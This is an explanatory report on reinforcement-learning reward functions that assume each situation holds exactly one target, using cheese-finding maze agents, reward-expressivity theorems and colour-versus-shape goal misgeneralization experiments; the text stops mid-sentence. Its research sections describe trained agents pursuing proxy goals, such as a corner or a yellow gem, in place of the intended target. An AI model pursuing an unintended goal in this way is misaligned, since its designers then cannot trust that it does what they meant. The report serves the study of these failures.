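# Reward functions that assume a single intended goal

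## Rewards, goals and the assumption of a single target

A reward function is a rule that assigns a number to what an agent does or brings about. Reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, uses such rules to train programs by trial and error, changing the program so that the numbers it receives later are as large as possible. Designers usually write the rule with a particular thing in mind, such as the exit of a maze or the ball a robot should fetch. They often also assume that every situation contains exactly one such thing. Answer keys with one correct answer per question and test suites that accept only one repair of a software bug rest on the same assumption. The assumption is false when a situation contains nothing of the kind the designer wanted, or several things of that kind, or when the designer's demands conflict. Researchers have studied these failures in separate literatures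 and have no common name for them.

Maze, one of sixteen simple video games that *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* (2019) describes for testing learning agents, shows the problem. The player is a mouse that must find "the sole piece of cheese" to earn a reward. The game builds each maze with Kruskal's algorithm, which removes walls until exactly one route joins any two open squares, so the mouse can always reach the cheese.

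"Reach the cheese" is a clear instruction in the original maze. In a maze with the same walls but no cheese, it refers to nothing, and in another maze with a piece of cheese in each of two corners, it could refer to either piece. The code that computes the reward will run without an error in all three mazes.

The target is the thing a designer means a rule to pick out in a given situation. The single-target assumption is the belief that every situation contains exactly one target. This report uses the term for convenience, and it is not established in the literature.

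### States, policies and returns

A state is everything about the situation that affects what happens next, which here means the positions of the mouse, the walls and the cheese. An action is a move the mouse can make. A policy is the rule an agent uses to choose actions. It may involve chance, so π(a | s) is the probability of taking action a in state s. Each action leads to a new state s′, and the reward function R(s, a, s′) assigns a number to that step. Suppose the number is 10 when the mouse lands on the cheese and 0 otherwise. Landing on the cheese also ends the episode, which is one run through one maze.

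The return is the sum of the rewards over a run, with later rewards scaled down:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

The discount factor γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how steeply later rewards shrink. Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, gives an example with γ = 0.99, where a reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if it arrives after 15 steps and 0.84 if it arrives after 17. A cheese worth 10 would be worth 8.6 or 8.4. This small difference is the only thing in the mouse's reward that favours a short route over a slightly longer one.

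An optimal policy has an expected return from every state that is at least as high as any other policy's. There may be many such policies, since two routes of equal length do equally well, so we consider the whole set of optimal policies. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that this set is never empty when the numbers of states and actions are finite and γ is below 1. This is true even in a maze with no cheese, where every policy earns 0 and is therefore optimal.

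### What people call the goal

The intended goal is what the designer wanted the system to achieve, such as a mouse finding food wherever there is food. The specification is whatever defines success in practice. For the mouse, it is the rule that gives a reward of 10 for landing on cheese. For other systems, it may be a test suite, an answer key or a set of human ratings. An observer may describe the trained mouse as heading for the cheese, for anything yellow, or for the top-right corner. Each description is an inference from behaviour, so it is more accurate to write "the goal the system appears to pursue".

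Misspecification occurs when the specification rewards something other than what the designer wanted. In goal misgeneralization, a trained agent stays competent in new situations but pursues a goal other than the intended one, which can happen even when the specification was sound.

The word "goal" is also ambiguous. It can mean a target state, which is a condition of the world that an agent's actions tend to bring about, like the mouse being on the cheese square. It can also mean a success metric, which is a quantity that measures how well the agent does, like the return. The two are connected, because training against a metric produces a policy that leads to certain states, but an agent that reliably heads for cheese need not represent the reward value of 10 anywhere.

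Designers mostly think in terms of target states but have to write down metrics, and in translating one into the other they overlook the empty maze. The metric has a value in every maze, including any where the target state does not exist.

Much of the field treats the metric as the goal. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of the standard textbook by Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto, states the "reward hypothesis" that everything we mean by goals and purposes can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal. The chapter also describes reward as the designer's way of telling the agent what to achieve.

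In *The syntax and semantics of goals*, Abel and Ho (2026) argue that a reward of "7" means nothing on its own. Reward numbers get their meaning from the preferences over policies that they express. Doubling every reward in the maze leaves the order of the policies unchanged, so the rewards still convey the same message.

Some preferences cannot be expressed in this form. Abel and Ho consider a designer who sorts policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, and they report a theorem that, for some such sortings, no reward function that depends only on the most recent state can express the designer's preference. For example, suppose a mouse reaches the same second junction whether it turns left or right at the first, and the designer accepts left-left and right-right but not the mixed routes. If left-left and right-right both earn the maximum reward, then either turn is equally good at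 each junction, so the mixed routes earn the maximum too.

### What "the" adds

If the reward is a message, its content in the maze is roughly "reach the cheese". Philosophers have argued about the word "the" for more than a century.

Russell (1905), in *On Denoting*, held that "the", strictly used, involves uniqueness. On his analysis, "the mouse reached the cheese" makes three claims about cheese: there is some, there is at most one piece, and the mouse reached it. With C for "is a piece of cheese" and M for "the mouse reached it", the sentence becomes

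∃x (Cx ∧ ∀y (Cy → y = x) ∧ Mx).

The speaker asserts all of this, so the sentence is false in the empty maze and in the maze with two pieces, even if the mouse is sitting on one of them. Russell's own example was the present King of France. There is no such king, so every statement of this form about him is false. Russell knew that ordinary speech is looser, and that people say "the son of So-and-so" even when So-and-so has several sons. He thought "a son" would be more correct.

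Strawson (1950), in *On referring*, replied that a speaker who calls the king of France wise presupposes, rather than asserts, that France has a king. The speaker also presupposes that the context settles which individual is meant. If there is no king, the statement is neither true nor false. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peter Frederick Strawson*, on this view a hearer would naturally respond with something like "What do you mean?" rather than "That is false."

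The dispute is still open. Russell answered in 1957 by imagining a law that bars from office anyone who considers it false that the Ruler of the Universe is wise. He thought an atheist who used Strawson's doctrine to keep a post would look "somewhat shifty". *Descriptions* (2004), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes later evidence on both sides. People hesitate over "the present king of France read *Anna Karenina*" but readily say it is false that he wrote it. The entry also describes linguists who deny that uniqueness is part of the meaning of "the". For example, after an accident someone can say "the ambulance took me to the hospital" without suggesting that the town has only one. Listeners fill in what the words leave out by using the context or by asking.

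The difference between Russell and Strawson matters for the mouse because a reward function can't capture the distinctions either of them draws. The function must return a number at every step, and it returns 0 both when the maze is empty and when there is a piece of cheese that the mouse misses. On Russell's theory, "The mouse did not reach the cheese" has two readings. On the first, there is exactly one piece of cheese and the mouse failed to reach it. On the second, it is just not true that there is exactly one piece and the mouse reached it, which is also the case whenever there is no cheese. A reward of 0 does not distinguish these readings, and no number represents Strawson's third option, that the question of whether the mouse reached the cheese does not arise.

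The maze with two pieces of cheese causes a different problem. Code that gives a reward of 10 for landing on cheese implements "a cheese", and this matched "the cheese" only because the game put exactly one piece in each maze. Other code might store the coordinates of one piece and give the reward only there, so that an accident of programming determines which piece counts. Russell discusses a similar proposal by the logician Gottlob Frege, who assigned a conventional stand-in to any description that doesn't fit exactly one thing. Under this proposal, "the King of France" denotes the empty class, and "the only son" of a man with ten children denotes the class of all his sons. Russell allowed that this might lead to no logical error but called it "plainly artificial". The default 0 and the reward for any piece of cheese are similar stand-ins, except that the programmer need not have chosen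 them deliberately.

Reserving a special number, say −1, for mazes without cheese would not help the mouse. If every run in the empty maze earns −1, the policies tie just as they did at 0. Adding an action, such as reporting that there is no cheese, and rewarding its correct use would help. This would allow abstention, which means declining to answer or act, and saying so, because no answer or action is warranted. But the designer would have to foresee the failure and build a check for it.

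*From Pixels to BFS* (2026), which tests whether AI models can solve mazes from pictures, includes a check of this sort. The model must report whether it found the start and the goal, whether any path joins them, and the length and moves of a shortest path. Some of the mazes are deliberately unsolvable, so the model can report that no path exists, and it fails the whole maze if it is wrong about whether the goal can be reached.

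Neither Russell nor Strawson was writing about machines. Abel and Ho also borrow from linguistics, but they use it to separate the form of a goal from its meaning, and they do not discuss definite descriptions. The comparison with "the" only organizes scattered material, and no experimental result depends on it.

### Where the assumption enters, and how it fails

A specification can assume a single target in three places. The most visible is the situation, where the designer assumes that each maze, question or bug has one target. Game designers often build levels so that at least part of this assumption holds. *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning* describes a heist game that places its locks and keys so that the player can always reach the gem, and a climbing game that leaves out any enemy that would make a level unsolvable. This precaution is sensible, but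 it also means that an agent trained on these games never meets a level where success is impossible.

The designer also assumes that only one goal fits the agent's training data. *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023) examines one of fifteen networks that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find cheese in mazes, for a reward of 10. The first network was trained only on mazes with the cheese in the top-right square, the second on mazes with it somewhere in the top-right two-by-two block, and so on up to fifteen by fifteen. For the first network, "go to the cheese" and "go to the top-right corner" fit the training data equally well. Going to the corner is a proxy goal, which calls for much the same behaviour as the intended goal in training but different behaviour elsewhere. The assumption about the data failed even though every maze had one piece of cheese,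 as the assumption of one target per situation requires.

Finally, when we speak of the intended goal, we assume that the designer has a single goal. A person who builds a cheese-finding mouse may want it to be fast, search thoroughly and leave the wiring alone, without ever having ranked these aims.

The first assumption, that the situation contains one target, can fail in three ways. One is that the target is missing, either because nothing in the situation fits the specification, as in the empty maze, or because what fits cannot be reached, as in a maze where the cheese is walled in.

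A task has multiple targets when several things fit the specification, or would satisfy the designer, and the intended one isn't stated. This does harm only if the choice matters to someone or if the scoring accepts too few of the candidates. *From Pixels to BFS* guards against the second problem by accepting any of a maze's shortest paths from a stored list, but the list holds at most fifty. An open six-by-six grid has 252 shortest paths between opposite corners, so in a maze with few walls a correct answer could be missing from the list.

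A specification is contradictory when its requirements cannot all be met at once. For example, the mouse may be told to reach the cheese and to stay out of the top-right corner when the cheese is in that corner. In one sense the target is missing again, since no run satisfies both requirements. Unlike the empty maze, however, this case involves a trade-off, because the mouse can meet either requirement alone and the designer has to say which one gives way.

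## What optimisation does when the target is missing, multiple or contradictory

An ideal optimiser knows its surroundings completely and always follows a policy with the highest expected return. No trained system is ideal in this sense, but the case is useful because only the reward function is left to explain the behaviour. The values below are this report's own calculations. Unless stated otherwise, they assume a discount factor of 0.9 and a reward of 1 for landing on the cheese, which also ends the run. A reward on the nth step is therefore multiplied by 0.9ⁿ⁻¹.

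### A missing target

If the maze has no cheese, every policy has a return of 0, so the reward function doesn't rank searching every corridor above gnawing the wiring. Skalse and Abate (2024) call a reward function "trivial" when all policies have the same expected return (*On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*). The same code can be trivial in one maze and not in another, so a designer can't find the problem just by reading the code.

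Suppose the designer adds a cost of 0.01 per step to make the mouse hurry, and the maze has an exit two steps away that ends the run. Wandering forever is now worth

−0.01 × (1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + …) = −0.01 / (1 − 0.9) = −0.1,

while leaving is worth −0.01 − 0.009 = −0.019. The optimiser leaves, and a mouse that learns well will learn to leave too.

Leaving is optimal because it ends the cost per step, which has little to do with the absence of cheese. Anything else that ends the run in two steps, such as falling down a drain, is also worth −0.019. If nothing ends the run, every policy is worth −0.1 and all policies tie again. If the designer had chosen a bonus of 0.01 per step instead of a cost, staying forever would be worth 0.1 and leaving only 0.019, so the mouse would stay.

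The step penalty also makes the mouse leave without the cheese when the cheese is too far away. A piece n steps away is worth 0.9ⁿ⁻¹ − 0.1 × (1 − 0.9ⁿ), which comes to −0.013 at 25 steps and −0.022 at 26. Leaving is worth −0.019, so the mouse fetches cheese only if it is at most 25 steps away. Someone who sees the mouse leave without cheese can't tell whether the maze was empty or the cheese was more than 25 steps away.

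Without a discount factor, the problem is worse. If a policy might leave the agent stuck forever, incurring a cost at each step, its expected cost is infinite. When every available route carries some such risk, a route with a 1% risk has the same infinite expected cost as one with a 99% risk. Researchers in automated planning long avoided this by assuming it could not happen. Kolobov, Mausam and Weld (2012), in *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends*, point out that the widely studied "stochastic shortest path" problems require the goal to be reachable from every state. Such a model cannot represent an airplane that might crash if it flies into a storm, and they propose three classes of problem that can.

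A designer might instead want the mouse to report when a maze is empty, with a penalty for false reports. The reward would then have to depend on what the mouse could have reached as well as on what it did. Skalse and Abate call such tasks "modal", and give the example of instructing an agent to always be able to return to its starting point. They prove that an ordinary reward function can express a modal task in any one environment, but that no single reward function can do so in every environment, unless the task only appears to depend on what is possible. The designer would therefore have to check each maze for reachable cheese and write a reward to suit it, a check that seemed unnecessary when the designer assumed a single target.

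### Multiple targets

Suppose one piece of cheese is three steps from the mouse and another is five steps away in the opposite direction. With a discount factor of 0.9, the near piece is worth 0.9² = 0.81 and the far piece 0.9⁴ ≈ 0.656, so the optimiser takes the near one. The discount factor determines this choice even if the designer never considered which piece the mouse should take.

The discount factor can even override a preference that the designer wrote down. Suppose the far piece is better cheese and the designer gives it a reward of 1.1. With a discount factor of 0.9, it is worth 0.722, and the mouse still takes the near piece. With a discount factor of 0.99, the far piece is worth 1.057 and the near piece 0.980, so the mouse takes the far piece. Designers often choose the discount factor to make learning stable, and may not notice that it also determines which piece the mouse takes.

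The best policy also depends on the rule for ending a run. If the mouse can carry on after its first piece, the best policy collects both, near piece first, for a return of 0.81 + 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 1.159. Changing this rule takes one line of code here, and it changes the task from "fetch a piece" to "fetch all the pieces".

If both pieces are three steps away, each is worth 0.81 and the reward doesn't favour either. A program that breaks ties by taking the first action on its list will always turn the same way, and one that picks at random will split its visits between the two. In a learned system the two estimates will rarely be exactly equal, so a small error in one of them determines the choice. The tie ends after the first step. Once the mouse has moved left, the left-hand piece is two steps away and the other is four, so an optimiser won't turn back. In the empty maze, going back and forth is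 as good as any other behaviour.

### Contradictory requirements

In the earlier example, the mouse must reach the cheese but stay out of the top-right corner. If the cheese is in that corner, no run can meet both requirements. An all-or-nothing reward is 1 only when a run meets both, so every policy gets 0, as in the empty maze.

Partial credit removes the tie. Suppose a run earns one point for each requirement it meets and loses 0.01 per step, ignoring discounting. Fetching the cheese takes 12 steps and scores 1 − 0.12 = 0.88. Leaving by the exit two steps away scores 1 − 0.02 = 0.98, because the mouse has stayed out of the corner. The two requirements carry equal weight, so the optimiser meets the one that takes fewer steps, which is avoiding the corner.

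Adding requirements can make this worse. If the designer also awards a point for finishing within ten steps, leaving scores 1.98 and fetching the cheese still scores 0.88. The mouse was built to fetch the cheese, but it now scores more by doing almost nothing, because that satisfies the two minor rules. The designer can reverse the result by making the cheese worth more than 2.10 points, but then the mouse ignores the other two rules.

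Skalse and Abate prove that a single reward function can reproduce a ranking of policies based on several rewards only if the ranking amounts to a weighted sum of them. A cleverer rule for combining the requirements into one reward function therefore can't generally avoid these exchange rates, because the weights set them. Apart from degenerate cases, the result rules out strict priority, in which the second requirement matters only as a tie-breaker. It also rules out ranking policies by their lowest expected reward or by how many of their expected rewards clear a threshold.

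A threshold count differs from the partial credit above when the mouse acts at random. A mouse that tosses a coin to choose between the cheese and the exit meets each of the original two requirements half the time. Ignoring step costs, it averages one point under partial credit, the same as a mouse that always leaves. If the designer counts only requirements that a policy meets at least 90% of the time, the coin-tossing mouse scores 0 and the mouse that always leaves scores 1.

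The theorem sets a strict standard, because the reward must reproduce the whole ranking of policies, down to the worst. A designer who cares only about the best policy can use a reward that gets the rest of the ranking wrong. In a known, finite maze, for example, a penalty of 100 for entering the corner will keep an ideal optimiser out of it. Skalse and Abate use the stricter standard because training in complex environments rarely finds the best policy, so the order of the others matters. That seems right for trained systems, but the result is then less damaging for small problems that a computer can solve exactly.

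### Why regret is zero when nothing can succeed

Regret is the shortfall between the return a policy earns and the best return that any policy could earn in the same situation. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, write it as

G(π; θ) = max V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ),

where θ is a particular maze, V is the expected return, and the maximum is over all policies π′. With the plain reward for cheese, a mouse that wanders aimlessly in a maze with cheese three steps away has a regret of 0.81 − 0 = 0.81. In the empty maze its regret is 0 − 0 = 0, and so is every other policy's. The all-or-nothing reward for contradictory requirements gives the same result.

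Some training methods use regret to choose what an agent practises on. In *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020) train a program to build mazes in which a second agent does much better than the learner. Both agents earn the same in an impossible maze, so the builder scores zero for it. A builder trained only to lower the learner's return would score well with such a maze, and Dennis and colleagues show one producing mazes with unreachable goals.

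Abdel Sadek and colleagues used a maze generator that sometimes walled in the cheese by chance, making the maze unsolvable. This happened in about 18% of mazes with cheese in the corner and 7% of mazes with cheese elsewhere. When they selected mazes for low return, unsolvable ones made up around 80% of the stored training mazes in most of their runs. The resulting agents did not perform well in any kind of maze, probably because, as the researchers hypothesise, an agent that never receives a reward has nothing to learn from.

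Giving unsolvable levels a regret of zero depends on knowing the best achievable return, which trainers have to estimate in complex environments. *No Regrets* (2024) reports that ranking levels by the learner's failure rate works well if every level is solvable, because the failure rate then tracks regret closely. When the researchers included unsolvable levels, the ranking put them first and performed poorly. The regret estimate in *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (Mead, Lacerda and colleagues, 2026) has a similar problem, because it relies on a learned prediction of future reward that may be too optimistic about an impossible level. The researchers therefore set the score to zero for any level the agent has never solved. This keeps out impossible levels, but it also gives a zero to solvable levels that the agent has not yet solved.

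With the earlier step penalty of 0.01 and the exit added, a mouse that wanders forever in the empty maze has a regret of −0.019 − (−0.1) = 0.081, so it can learn to leave. In the maze with cheese three steps away, the same mouse has a regret of about 0.883. A trainer that selects for high regret would therefore still spend its time on mazes with cheese. This makes sense for teaching an agent to find cheese, but the agent's behaviour in an empty maze will then depend on habits it formed in mazes with cheese.

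### Whether a reward can express "any of these will do"

A designer who foresees several targets might be happy with any of them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) formalise this idea in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*. They define a set of acceptable policies as any non-empty collection of deterministic policies, which always take the same action in the same state. A reward function expresses the set if all the acceptable policies share the highest possible value from the starting state and every other policy has a lower one. In a looser version, the acceptable policies may differ in value as long as each has a higher value than every unacceptable one.

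The maze with cheese at three and five steps shows how these versions differ. Only one route joins any two squares, so a deterministic mouse that reacts only to its current square either goes straight to a piece or never arrives, because doubling back would bring it to a square where it repeats its earlier move. With a reward of 1 on each piece, the acceptable policies are worth 0.81 if they lead to the near piece and 0.656 if they lead to the far one, and all other policies are worth 0. These rewards satisfy the looser version, but an optimiser will always choose the near piece. To satisfy the strict version, the designer has to raise the reward on the far piece to about 1.235, so that reaching either piece is worth 0.81.

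That correction works only in this maze. If the two pieces swap places, the one worth 1.235 is three steps away and the other is five, and the imbalance grows. Abel and colleagues prove more generally that a task may be expressible in each of several environments even though no single reward function expresses it in all of them. A designer who doesn't know which environment the agent will face may therefore be unable to write a suitable reward.

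Their best-known theorem is that for some sets of acceptable policies, no Markov reward function, meaning one that depends only on the agent's most recent experience, can express the set. The earlier case of the mouse that may turn left twice or right twice but may not mix its turns is an example.

The arithmetic behind this is easy to see with a robot that takes one glove from each of two drawers. Both drawers hold a red glove and a blue glove, and the owner will accept either matching pair. The robot's state records which drawer it is at but not what it is holding. Let a and b be the rewards for taking red and blue from the first drawer, and c and d the rewards for red and blue from the second. The four policies are worth:

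- red, red: a + 0.9c
- blue, blue: b + 0.9d
- red, blue: a + 0.9d
- blue, red: b + 0.9c

The values of the two matching pairs add up to a + b + 0.9(c + d), and so do those of the two mismatched pairs. If both matching pairs were worth more than both mismatched ones, their sum would have to be larger, so no choice of numbers works, even under the looser version. A reward of 1 for every red glove, for instance, makes red-red the best policy, with a value of 1.9, but makes blue-blue the worst, with a value of 0.

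Skalse and Abate show that a set of policies can be the optimal set under some reward function if and only if it contains every policy that takes only permitted actions, with the permitted actions specified separately for each state. A set of several acceptable policies can fail this condition, because permitting red and blue at both drawers also permits the mismatched pairs. A single deterministic policy always meets it, because each state has one permitted action. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) constructs a suitable reward function by giving a reward of +1 for the action that the desired policy would take and −1 for any other.

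The theorem does not hold for every finite environment, although Abel and Ho state it that way informally. If the robot had only one drawer, a reward of 1 for each acceptable glove and 0 for the rest would express any set. Abel and colleagues tested how common the problem is by drawing random sets in small environments, typically with four states and three actions. In nearly every condition they tried, some sets were inexpressible, and the share grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets may not resemble what designers want, so these results cannot be used to estimate how often the problem arises in practice.

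Abel and colleagues provide an algorithm that finds a suitable reward function or shows that none exists. It runs in polynomial time and works by comparing the acceptable policies with those that differ from one of them by a single action. The designer must still list the states and the acceptable policies, which is realistic for two drawers but not for a household robot.

The designer can easily fix the glove problem by recording the first glove's colour in the state and giving a reward of 1 for a second glove that matches. Both matching pairs are then worth 0.9. *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) explores another option, which is to use more than one reward signal. Ignoring discounting, one signal could add 1 for red at the first drawer and subtract 1 for red at the second, and another could do the opposite. Only the matching pairs would keep both totals at zero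 or above.

### What a preference must be like for a reward to express it

In *Settling the Reward Hypothesis*, Bowling, Martin and colleagues (2022) ask which goals a Markov reward function can express. They treat a goal as a preference between histories (sequences of observations and actions) or between gambles over histories. One policy is better than another if, from some point on, the designer prefers the histories it tends to produce. They prove that a Markov reward function and a discount factor that may vary from step to step can represent the preference if and only if it satisfies five axioms. Completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity come from John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's expected utility theory, while the fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, is new.

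The fifth axiom concerns what happens when the same step comes before two different histories. That step may shrink the difference in value between them, or remove it, but can't reverse it. In symbols, if t is the first step and h the rest of the history, the value must have the form

u(t · h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h).

The glove owner's preference breaks this rule. The owner wants the second glove to match the first, so changing the first glove from red to blue reverses which colour the owner prefers for the second.

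Contradictory requirements tend to conflict with continuity, the axiom that if A is better than B and B is better than C, then some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Suppose A is getting the cheese without entering the corner, B is going home with nothing, and C is entering the corner. A designer for whom the corner is absolutely forbidden will prefer A to B, but will prefer B to any gamble that includes a chance of C. No gamble is exactly as good as B, so no reward function represents this preference. Bowling and colleagues find a similar failure in goals that maximise one reward while keeping the expected total of another above a limit. Such goals can violate both continuity and independence, the axiom that mixing each of two options with a third in the same proportion should not change which of them is better.

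The missing target raises a question about completeness, which requires the designer to rank any two options or be indifferent between them. Bowling and colleagues distinguish indifference from having no preference at all. Someone may be equally happy with an apple or a banana but have no way of comparing justice with mercy. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) treats completeness as a real restriction, because anyone who accepts the reward hypothesis can encode only goals whose options are all comparable. The designer of the cheese-finding mouse may never have thought about empty mazes, and would object if the mouse chewed through a cable in one. The reward function nevertheless gives all policies there the same value, just as it would if the designer had considered empty mazes and did not mind what the mouse did in them.

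## Agents tested where the target they were trained on is absent

The reward function gives an ideal optimiser no reason to prefer any action in a maze without its target. A trained network will still act, and its behaviour depends on how it learned to recognise the target. The clearest test of this used a yellow line.

### The yellow line

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) replaced the cheese in the Maze game with a yellow diagonal line. The line appeared at a random place in each maze, and the agent earned a reward only by reaching it. Once the agent could do this reliably, the researchers put it in mazes with no yellow line. These mazes contained a yellow gem, which had the line's colour, and a red diagonal line, which had its shape.

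The agent occasionally got stuck in a corner. Excluding those runs, and mazes where it had to cross the red line to reach the gem, it went to the gem 89% of the time (n = 102, standard error about three percentage points), so it clearly favoured the gem. Both objects were placed at random, so the agent could not have been heading for a favourite location, as it could have been in the paper's CoinRun and cheese-maze experiments.

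Whether the agent made a mistake depends on what the designer wanted. At least four intended goals fit the training mazes equally well:

| What the designer wanted | Target in the test maze | Going to the gem |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of any colour | The red line | Wrong |
| Yellow objects of any shape | The gem | Right |
| Any object in the maze | Either one | Right, as the red line would be |
| Yellow lines only | None | Pointless, as the red line would be |

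The experiment's caption describes the result as goal misgeneralization "if it is meant to collect lines and not gems". The main text is less careful and presents the result as evidence that a correct reward function does not guarantee correct generalization. That assumes one of the two objects was the correct choice, but nothing in the training established that.

The paper's formal definition doesn't settle the matter either. It requires that the agent earn little reward in the new setting and that its path look more like the pursuit of some goal than the output of an arbitrary policy. If only yellow lines are still rewarded, every policy earns nothing in the test maze, so the first condition always holds. An agent that walked purposefully to the red line would then meet the definition, and so would one that walked to the gem. To tell them apart, someone has to write a new reward for the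 test maze, which requires deciding what the original reward was intended to encourage.

Better training against the same reward would not help. Abdel Sadek and colleagues prove that an agent trained to keep its worst-case expected regret low will not misgeneralize in their sense. But every policy has zero regret in a maze without a yellow line, so this training does not constrain what the agent does there. Langosco and colleagues suggest more varied training mazes or a network with different built-in tendencies. Either could change which object the agent goes to, but the designer would first have to decide which object it should go to.

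### Retraining the agent with different random seeds

Ramanauskas and Şimşek (2023), in *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning*, first reran the original code and found that objects were often missing from the images given to the network. The game draws each maze at 512 by 512 pixels but shrinks the image to 64 by 64 before the network receives it. In a sample of 100 mazes, the shrinking erased the line about half the time and the gem about 20% of the time. Objects that survived were only one to four coloured pixels, which leaves little shape to recognise.

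Ramanauskas and Şimşek consider the original result relatively weak for this reason. By a rough calculation, an agent with no preference would reach the gem first about 65% of the time. This assumes that the two objects vanish from the pictures independently, and that the agent goes to whichever one is visible, choosing with equal probability if both or neither are visible. Poor visibility could therefore explain part of the 89%, but probably not all of it.

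The line must often have been invisible during training too, so the agent would have had plenty of practice in mazes where its input showed no target. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suggest that it may have learned a routine for searching these mazes, such as following the left-hand wall.

The researchers built a simpler version of the game to remove these problems. Every maze was five squares by five and had no dead ends, so neither object could block the way to the other. They redrew the lines and gems in pure colours that stayed visible when the image was shrunk. Training one agent took about 40 minutes on a graphics processor instead of 40 hours, and they trained more than 1,000 agents.

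In most conditions the researchers trained 100 agents with the same procedure, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the network's starting weights, the order of random events in training and, here, the mazes the agent practised on. They then ran each agent in the same 1,000 unfamiliar mazes. They used the average length of a run to measure competence, since a trained agent needed about 4 steps to reach an object and one moving at random needed 96. To measure preference, they recorded the share of runs in which the agent reached a given object first.

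An agent heading for one object will sometimes step on the other by accident. To measure how often, the researchers paired a yellow line with an invisible object, and the agent touched the invisible object first in about 20% of runs. They therefore treated 80% as a full preference, since an agent that reaches the gem first in 80% of runs may be reaching the line by accident in the other 20%.

The first agent the researchers trained went to the yellow gem rather than the red line, as in the original experiment. Most of the 100 agents did the same, but several had no preference and were just as competent. When the researchers replaced the red line with a green one, many agents went to the line and others still went to the gem. With a blue line, some agents lost much of their competence.

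### Why the line's colour mattered

The network receives each image as three grids of numbers, for red, green and blue. Yellow has high red and green values and no blue, so a network can learn to detect a yellow line from either the red grid or the green grid. Both work equally well in training, and the random seed influences which one the network relies on.

In the green grid, a pure green line looks identical to the yellow line from training, and a pure red line doesn't show up. An agent that relies on this grid should therefore go to a green line, but pass over a red line and go to the yellow gem. An agent that relies on the red grid should do the reverse. The apparent preference for colour over shape may have been a preference for whichever object showed up in one grid.

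Ramanauskas and Şimşek tested this with 100 new agents trained on plain black backgrounds, because the original background textures favoured some colours over others. Given a red line and a green line, the agents split roughly evenly, although many had no strong preference. If the explanation is right, the agents that favour green over red should also favour the yellow gem over the red line. They tended to, and the first preference accounted for 56% of the variation in the second (R² = 0.56), a looser fit than the researchers had expected. One agent preferred the green line to the red line and the red line to the yellow gem, so it seems to have learned something about shape as well.

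In another experiment, Ramanauskas and Şimşek trained 100 agents to find a red line on a black background, which appears only in the red grid. They then offered the agents a yellow line and a red gem. The yellow line is identical to the training line in the red grid, so the agents should have gone to it, but about half went to the gem. The researchers say they cannot explain this. The colour grids probably explain much of the agents' behaviour with yellow lines, but they do not fully explain what these networks learn.

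### Rare agents

The researchers also trained 512 agents to find a white line, which appears in all three grids, and tested each agent on eleven pairs of objects. One agent strongly preferred a white gem to a yellow line and was still highly competent. Another did worse than random movement when both lines were a single pure colour. A third had no colour preference and was competent in every test.

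These oddities are unlikely to be measurement noise, because each figure comes from 1,000 mazes. How common they are is much less certain, because a single case among 512 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 90. The researchers also searched a large table of results for anything unusual, and such a search will usually find something.

Ramanauskas and Şimşek also ran some agents in mazes where both objects were invisible, the closest these experiments come to the empty maze. Some agents still reached an object in 38 steps on average, far fewer than the 96 that random movement takes. They do not know how these agents did it, but the agents had acquired a habit for mazes with no visible target, although their designers had not set out to teach one.

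### What one trained network can show

Langosco and colleagues report that their agents behaved consistently across several random seeds. This doesn't conflict with the later results, since most of the 100 agents also preferred the gem to the red line. If nine seeds in ten produce a gem-seeking agent, there is a 59% chance that five agents trained with different seeds will all seek the gem, so a handful of repeats can easily miss a minority that behaves differently.

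A claim about what an agent has learned to seek needs tests with several alternatives as well as several seeds. Agents that scored the same when the alternative was the red line could score differently when it was the green line. With the red line alone, the agents had looked fairly uniform, and "it learned to seek yellow things" had seemed a reasonable summary. A claim based on one network and one pair of objects describes that network's behaviour with that pair, and may not hold if someone retrains the network.

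The setting limits how far these findings generalize. The mazes are tiny, and objects in photographs rarely have pure colours that disappear from one of the grids. Ramanauskas and Şimşek suspect that their mazes are too uniform for an agent to learn anything general about shape, and expect that more complex agents would show real preferences between colour and shape. They think large AI models may also have rare seed-dependent behaviours, but note that nobody could afford to retrain such a model hundreds of times to check.

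### A larger test in 2026

*Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (Brown and Young, 2026) comes closest to a recent replication, although it does not repeat the yellow-line test. Brown and Young trained 108 agents to find objects such as a red cross or a black ring. Twelve were trained on only one object, and the other 96 had a second round of training, usually on a different object. They tested every agent 100 times on each of the 276 possible pairs of 24 objects. Each object appears in 23 of those pairs, so an agent trained on one object faced 253 pairs without its target.

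The agents' choices were surprisingly orderly. For each agent, Brown and Young gave every object a score and assumed that the agent's chance of choosing one object over another depends only on the difference between the two scores. They fitted the scores to three quarters of the pairs and used them to predict which object the agent would reach more often in the rest. The predictions were right 89.73% of the time. The training didn't require the choices to be orderly, since the reward doesn't specify how to rank two objects that the agent was never meant to find.

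Shape mattered more than colour for these agents, the reverse of the 2022 result. The two studies used different networks and different colours, so the reversal has no single obvious cause, but image resolution is a plausible one. Brown and Young drew each object in a block of 16 by 16 pixels, while the original line and gem were at most a few pixels in the network's input. The original agents may not have favoured shape because they could barely detect it.

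Brown and Young also propose a simple model of how training on one object changes the value an agent places on others. Each feature has a salience, which determines how quickly the agent comes to value it. In the simplest version, where features do not affect one another and all values start at zero, let c be the salience of colour and s the salience of shape. If training gives the target a value of v, then

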